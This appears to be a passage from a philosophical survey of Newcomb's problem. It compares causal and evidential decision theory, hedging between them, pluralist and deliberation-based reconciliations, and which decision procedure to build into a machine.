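Requiring this kind of consistency can rule out combinations of preferences that many people find reasonable. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) gives the example of an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities supports both preferences, so Rinard's view makes the combination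 determinately impermissible. A pluralist who has to stick to one sharpening faces the same difficulty if MacAskill's two problems come a day apart, since neither theory supports one-boxing on the first day and two-boxing on the second.

If CDT and EDT have equal weight, Cardinal Hedging gives a definite verdict for one-boxing in the ordinary problem, because one-boxing's $979,000 lead under EDT exceeds two-boxing's $1,000 lead under CDT by $978,000. Two-boxing wins only if CDT has more than 979/980 of the total weight, or about 99.9%. If the weights stay equal, two-boxing wins only if the visible box holds more than $490,000.

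### Hedging when you don't know which theory is right

Cardinal Hedging takes its arithmetic from theories of choice under uncertainty, which other philosophers have also applied to uncertainty about decision theory itself. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that decision theory should take this uncertainty into account, and works out the consequences for the dispute between CDT and EDT. In the method set out in his 2014 thesis, an agent multiplies each act's value under each theory by her credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. By this method, even 1% credence in EDT is enough to favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

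His main evidence is that people's intuitions change with the stakes. He finds it clear that you should one-box when the visible box holds only gum and two-box when it holds a million lives, though neither theory supports both judgments. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, also reports an experiment in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher according to EDT. This pattern may explain how people think, but it is weaker evidence about how they should think.

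The wager is an argument that altruists should usually follow EDT even if they are much more confident in CDT. It has three premises. First, you should have some credence in EDT, because well-informed decision theorists disagree. Second, much more is at stake for an altruist under EDT than under CDT. Third, when far more is at stake under one theory, you should choose the act that does best under that theory, unless you have very little credence in the theory.

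To defend the second premise, MacAskill and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain medicine. The visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing is better by 8.8 expected lives under EDT, and two-boxing is better by one life under CDT. Someone with 99% credence in CDT should therefore two-box, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8. One-boxing would win only if the stakes under EDT were more than 11.25 times higher.

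The additional stakes come from other people. The universe is probably very large and may, over time, contain a vast number of people who reason as you do and face similar choices. Your one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, and so that many more lives will be saved. If your choice raised the probability of their one-boxing by only one percentage point, about 1,025 such people would be enough. These people make no difference under CDT, since you can't cause them to do anything. Nor do they matter to someone who cares only about her own money, like the chooser in the standard Newcomb's problem, so the wager gives her no extra reason to one-box.

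The argument depends on guesses about these distant people. If more of them tend to do the opposite of what you do, even EDT recommends two-boxing. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many people may be saved either way, so you need a further principle to say which outcome is better. MacAskill and colleagues show that the argument works with one leading principle, but admit this principle can conflict with the idea that a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. They also think it is an open question whether you should hedge between decision theories.

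One argument for hedging shows how uncertainty differs from indeterminacy. In it, a book arrives from the year 10,000. Our descendants have discovered the correct decision theory, and the book applies it to your exact problem. It costs $5 to read. If you are unsure which theory is correct and lives are at stake, it would be reckless not to pay. But if Bales is right, you would learn only that permissibility is indeterminate, and you would have wasted $5. A pluralist who hedges therefore can't defend this as insurance against having the wrong theory. She could say instead that she has some reason to care about how well an act does on each sharpening, but an opponent of compromise will deny she has any such reason.

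### Comparing values and choosing weights

You can add the values that two theories give an act only if those values are on the same scale. Bales leaves it to supporters of Cardinal Hedging to explain how these values relate to the values of outcomes and to ordinary utilities. A pluralist can borrow MacAskill and colleagues' answer, which is that EDT and CDT both start from the values you already place on outcomes and differ only in which probabilities they use. A life or a dollar therefore counts the same in both.

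This scale makes the wager work, but it doesn't always favor EDT. MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which the stakes are higher under CDT. The visible box holds $10,000 for a good charity, and the opaque box may hold $20,000 for it. Your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that cancels out an equal amount of good. CDT favors two-boxing by $10,000, while EDT favors one-boxing by only $4,800.

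This answers the charge of rigging, but a causalist has another objection. One-boxing's lead under EDT is how much better the news would be if you one-boxed, while two-boxing's lead under CDT is how much more money you would get by two-boxing. A causalist can agree that both leads are measured in dollars and still deny that good news should count against getting more money.

Justifying the weights is a bigger problem. MacAskill uses credences as weights. He objects that Robert Nozick, whose weights instead measured the "legitimate force" of each theory, can't explain why the theories should have one pair of weights and not another. The same objection applies to Cardinal Hedging, because if there is no fact about which theory is right, your credence that CDT is right can't supply its weight.

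Bales starts by giving every sharpening equal weight because he thinks none should be privileged, but he allows that this may be wrong. For example, if After-Alice is extremely similar to Alice, the sharpening on which they are the same person could deserve more weight. Similarly, you could weight decision theories by how well they fit our use of the word "rational", or by the number of versions of each that count as acceptable sharpenings.

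In the standard problem, the exact weights hardly matter. If we weighted the theories by decision theorists' votes in the PhilPapers survey, CDT would get about 78%, and one-boxing would still win easily. If every version of a theory counted equally, two-boxing would win only with more than 979 acceptable versions of CDT for each version of EDT. These results assume that $1 million is worth 1,000 times as much to you as $1,000. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million. With a perfect predictor, that makes the stakes about 99 times higher under EDT than under CDT, so two-boxing wins if CDT's weight is above about 99%.

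The weights matter much more when the stakes are even. MacAskill suggests putting $10 in the visible box and possibly $20 in the opaque one, again with a perfect predictor. Each theory's favored act is then $10 ahead, so the theory with more weight determines the choice. He feels almost no inclination to one-box here, and starts to feel one only when the opaque box may hold 20 times as much as the visible one. If the two acts balance at that ratio, EDT's weight is 1/20. A committed evidentialist would say they balance at a much lower ratio, so the dispute between the theories would continue as a dispute about their weights.

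Hedging can also require John to pay in the Torture case, where giving up a dollar does nothing for him except slightly lower his credence that he will be tortured. With equal weights, Cardinal Hedging requires him to pay if torture is worse for him than losing $100. Under MacAskill's rule, someone with only 1% credence in EDT should pay if torture is worse than losing a few thousand dollars. If paying is as foolish as it looks, this is a serious objection to both forms of hedging. Modest requires John neither to pay nor to keep his dollar.

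## Other ways both theories could be right

If permissibility is indeterminate, Newcomb's problem doesn't have to be settled in favor of either CDT or EDT. Philosophers have proposed other ways to find truth in both theories, but most of these give a definite answer about which boxes to take.

### Different standards for different cases

CDT and EDT each assume that one standard applies to every choice. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) calls this assumption rational monism and rejects it. He thinks a rational act always maximizes some quantity, but which quantity it maximizes depends on the choice.

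His case against using CDT everywhere includes an example called the Frustrater. You can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to thwart you divided the money yesterday, depending on what it expected you to take:

| | It predicted A | It predicted B | It predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
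| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Whatever you believe about the prediction, the CDT values of A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. A follower of CDT therefore never takes the envelope. But if the predictor is 99% reliable, people who take a box get at most $1 on average, so EDT favors the envelope. Spencer agrees with EDT here.

He is equally convinced that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he needs to explain why different standards apply. The ideal standard would be what each act will actually pay, but you can't follow it if you don't know what is in the boxes. He concludes that the standard that applies on each occasion is the best one that can guide you. A standard can guide you to an act only if you can know that the act is best by that standard, and can still know this on the supposition that you choose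 it.

CDT's standard passes this test in Newcomb's problem. If you suppose you will two-box, you become almost sure that the opaque box is empty, but two-boxing still looks $1,000 better. In the Frustrater, no option passes. If you suppose you will take A, then B almost certainly holds the $100, and vice versa. If you suppose you will take the envelope, each box probably holds $50. CDT's standard can't guide you here, so the next best standard applies.

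That standard isn't always EDT's. Spencer describes a series of standards from CDT to EDT. At the CDT end, you hold fixed the laws of nature and all the history you can't influence. With each step you hold less of the recent past fixed, until at the EDT end you hold nothing fixed. Spencer thinks you should use the first standard in the series that can guide you. In the Frustrater, this is the first one that doesn't hold the prediction fixed, and it favors the envelope, as EDT does.

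The intermediate standards matter in a more complicated case. You point at one of two boxes and get what's inside, plus $5 if you point with your right hand. An adversary has tried to put $100 in the box you won't point at. There are two adversaries you might face, one who predicts correctly 90% of the time and one who does so 50% of the time. A very reliable predictor assigned you the 90% adversary if it expected you to use your right hand, and the 50% adversary if it expected you to use your left. Under EDT you should use your left hand, because that is worth about $50 and using your right is worth about $15. Spencer thinks you should use your right hand, because it earns $5 more against either adversary. A standard that holds the adversary fixed, but not the adversary's prediction, gives Spencer's answer.

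Spencer ranks the standards by how much you could expect to earn by following each. In a computer simulation of 15,000 random decision problems, CDT's standard scored highest and EDT's lowest, though EDT's score was still 96% of CDT's. But he calculates expected earnings with unconditional probabilities, as the CDT formula does, so an evidentialist will say that he assumes what he should prove. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible scoring method that favors EDT, and he challenges evidentialists to produce one.

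His pluralism therefore favors CDT. It follows CDT in nearly all choices, including Newcomb's problem, where it requires two-boxing. It agrees with EDT about some of the cases that are difficult for CDT, including Lil's button. He also assumes that there is always a determinate fact about which acts are permissible, which Bales denies.

### A weighted average

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, combines the two theories within a single choice. He begins with a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine which you will do. Each act commits you to a bet on what they determine:

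| | They determine that you keep it down | They determine that you raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, and you can't affect the past or the laws, so on the usual versions of CDT you should raise it. But you can't win the $10, because if you raise your arm, the past and the laws can't have determined that you would keep it down. You can't lose the $10 either, for the same reason. You will lose $1 if you raise your arm and win $1 if you keep it down, so you should keep it down, as EDT recommends.

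Kment concludes that you should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every fact your decision doesn't affect. Suppose these facts determine what you will do. Then assuming that one-boxing is compatible with them amounts to assuming that you will one-box, which is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. In this situation you should use EDT. If the facts leave both acts open, the assumption tells you nothing about the boxes, and you should use CDT. If you aren't sure which situation you are in, you take an average:

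Value of A = w × (EDT value of A if the facts determine your act) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A if they don't)

Here w is your probability that the facts determine your act, given that they are compatible with A. If you start out thinking that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, the values in Newcomb's problem are:

| | Certain that the facts don't determine your act | Certain that they do |
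|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxing | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Between these extremes, the answer depends on your other beliefs. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable either way and w is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then better if w is more than 1/980. If you also think you are equally likely to take one box or two, a credence of just over 0.2% that the facts determine your act is enough to make one-boxing better. Few people can be that confident that their choices are undetermined, so most people should one-box if Kment is right.

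The threshold is 1/980, the same as for hedging between the theories, but the weights are easier to justify here because they are ordinary probabilities about how the world works. The account also gives each theory a substantial role, since each supplies the correct values under one of the two assumptions.

Kment has to reject the dominance argument for two-boxing, and he thinks Ahmed's bet gives independent reason to do so. More awkwardly, a small change in belief can cause a sudden jump in how the acts compare. Suppose you are certain that the facts make one of the acts 99.99% likely without determining it. On his view, you should two-box, which is $1,000 better. If you became certain that the facts do determine your act, you should one-box, which is $979,000 better. He replies that the jump is no surprise, because the probability that the box is full, given that one-boxing is compatible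 with the facts, also jumps from 50% to 99%. This explains where the jump comes from, but a critic could say that such a small change in belief shouldn't matter so much, and that it is therefore a mistake to evaluate acts on the assumption that they are compatible with the facts.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also thinks the right choice depends on how the setup works, but he explains why using only CDT. A realistic predictor could use statistical patterns to predict well enough for EDT to favor one-boxing, but Neal argues that you should still take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, presumably including one that is right 99% of the time, would have to simulate your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. If you think each is equally likely and care about the real chooser's winnings either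 way, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, while two-boxing has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, so evidentialists would make the right choice in this case, though their explanation of why it is right would be wrong.

### Agreement after deliberation

The dispute would also end if EDT, properly applied, recommended two-boxing. Ellery Eells thought it did for people who know their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) defends a version of this idea in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* by modeling deliberation as a process in time.

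When you start deliberating, the opaque box is 98 percentage points more likely to be full if you one-box than if you two-box. EDT recommends one-boxing until that gap falls below 0.1 percentage points, when the extra $1,000 from two-boxing outweighs the higher probability of getting $1 million if you one-box. The question is whether deliberating can shrink the gap that far.

Brian Skyrms argued in the 1980s that it often can't. In his model, you become more confident that you will perform whichever act currently looks better under EDT, and the gap between how good the two acts look closes as you approach certainty about what you will do. If you start out undecided, you lean increasingly toward one-boxing until the two acts look equally good. You stop there, almost sure that you will one-box but still with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts".

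Huttegger asks why you should stop thinking at that point. As long as your act is still evidence about the boxes, you may have more to learn about your own inclinations. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking even when the acts are tied, and any further narrowing puts two-boxing ahead. Even if you lean toward one-boxing for a while, you always end up moving toward two-boxing until you are certain you will do it.

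This works only if you think your choice depends entirely on your beliefs, your desires and the decision rule you accept. If you think the predictor knows something more about how you choose, the two theories may still disagree and you may one-box. Huttegger accepts this, but thinks someone in that position is not a fully effective agent.

A one-boxer can object that Huttegger has changed the problem. By the end of deliberation, you think the opaque box is just as likely to be full whichever act you choose, so you no longer believe that the predictor's 99% record with one-boxers applies to you. Neal rules this out by defining Newcomb's problem so that nothing you know, including how your deliberation is going, should change how reliable you think the prediction is given your choice. If Neal's definition is correct, Huttegger has shown how careful thinkers might avoid facing the problem, but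 the theories still disagree about anyone who does face it.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, asks whether the reconciliation extends to other problems. In one such problem, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where people will be, and he has already decided where to look. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

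Under EDT, without any deliberation of this kind, she should stay in Damascus. Death will probably find her in either city, so she may as well avoid the journey. Under CDT, once she is confident that she will choose one city, Death is probably there, so the other looks better. Some causalists conclude that she should use a chance device that sends her to Aleppo with probability 0.474.

To reconcile the theories here, an evidentialist would have to reach the same mixed choice by deliberating. Khan considers a form of deliberation she regards as plausible, in which the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays and the probability that he is there given that she flees move toward each other by equal amounts. Tereza becomes certain that she will stay if the two add up to more than 0.9, and certain that she will flee if they add up to less. With a 99% reliable Death, they are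 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so she stays.

She would reach 0.474 only if her deliberation took a less direct route and her act stopped being evidence about Death exactly when her probability of fleeing was 0.474. Khan considers such assumptions questionable. The route doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing wins as soon as the gap is small enough. So even if Huttegger is right about Newcomb's problem, the two theories still disagree about Tereza's. A pluralist could then say that permissibility is determinate in Newcomb's problem but indeterminate in Tereza's.

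### Judging acts and choosing agents

The last proposal is that the two camps answer different questions. One question is which act is rational for someone already facing the boxes, and the other is what kind of agent it is best to be, or which rule or policy it is best to follow. Bales's indeterminacy thesis is about the first question.

The two questions can have different answers without contradiction. If a billionaire gave $1 million to everyone who became gullible, it might be rational to become gullible, but the beliefs you then formed would be no better supported. In the same way, a two-boxer can wish she were the kind of person who takes one box, and even try to become that kind of person before the predictor examines her, while still thinking one-boxing is irrational.

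Writers on AI safety have often been more interested in the second question, because they want to know how machines should make decisions. Causalists can treat CDT as a standard for judging acts, including the act of building a machine, and the best machine to build by that standard may follow a procedure other than CDT.

Suppose you are designing a machine that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine your design before it fills the opaque box. If you build a one-boxer, the predictor will probably put the million in, and your design will be part of the cause. CDT and EDT therefore agree that a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. On Bales's view, it would be determinately permissible to build the one-boxer and determinately impermissible to build the two-boxer. But once the machine was in front of the boxes, it would be indeterminate whether it was permissible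 for the machine to take only one, if such standards apply to machines.

Now suppose the predictor filled the box yesterday, after forecasting which machine you would build, so your design can no longer affect what is in it. Under CDT you should build a two-boxer, which will get $1,000 more whatever the box contains. Under EDT you should build a one-boxer, because building one is evidence that the box is full. The choice between designs is then itself a Newcomb problem, and its answer is indeterminate if the original problem's is. So indeterminacy about acts can carry over to design, though it doesn't always.

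This example also shows that you can't reconcile the theories by assigning one question to each. Both theories apply to both questions, and when the design comes before the prediction, both recommend building one-boxers, so the case for building them doesn't support EDT over CDT. Evidentialists think that one-boxing is rational even for someone already facing the boxes.

Some people think the two questions should not be separated. Many of them favor functional decision theory, which takes into account the effects of your decision procedure, not just of your act. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, developed the theory. Its supporters argue that what makes a decision good can't depend on whether a brain or a computer makes it, and that a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well its followers do. If one-boxing is the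 right procedure to build into a machine, they say, it is also the right choice for a person.

A causalist can accept that the same standard applies to brains and computers and still reject the conclusion. She distinguishes evaluating an act from evaluating the decision to produce an agent that will perform it, and this distinction applies equally to people who train themselves. The claim that a theory should be judged by its followers' success is more controversial because it revives the argument from wealth, which two-boxers reject.

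The two questions may be less distinct for machines, however. Present technology can't simulate a person's thoughts, but a predictor with access to a machine's program could run a copy of it. If the machine couldn't tell whether it was the copy, reasoning like Neal's could lead even CDT to recommend one-boxing at the moment of choice.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* scores each theory by the average payoff that would result if a policymaker got a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education. If people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects their payoffs only through the acts it leads to, CDT scores at least as well as EDT.

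The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the theory people follow may also influence the prediction. Let Δ be how much getting everyone to follow CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing. CDT scores higher only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If the predictor looks only at people's age, sex and education, teaching them a different theory won't change its predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. If it can detect the theory's effects on their behavior or brain activity, Δ could be as high as 0.98, in which case EDT wins by $979,000.

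The measure clearly shows a policymaker which theory to promote, once she knows how the predictor works. It is less useful for deciding which act is rational, because it evaluates the consequences of getting people to adopt a theory. So a causalist could support teaching EDT in schools and still take both boxes herself.
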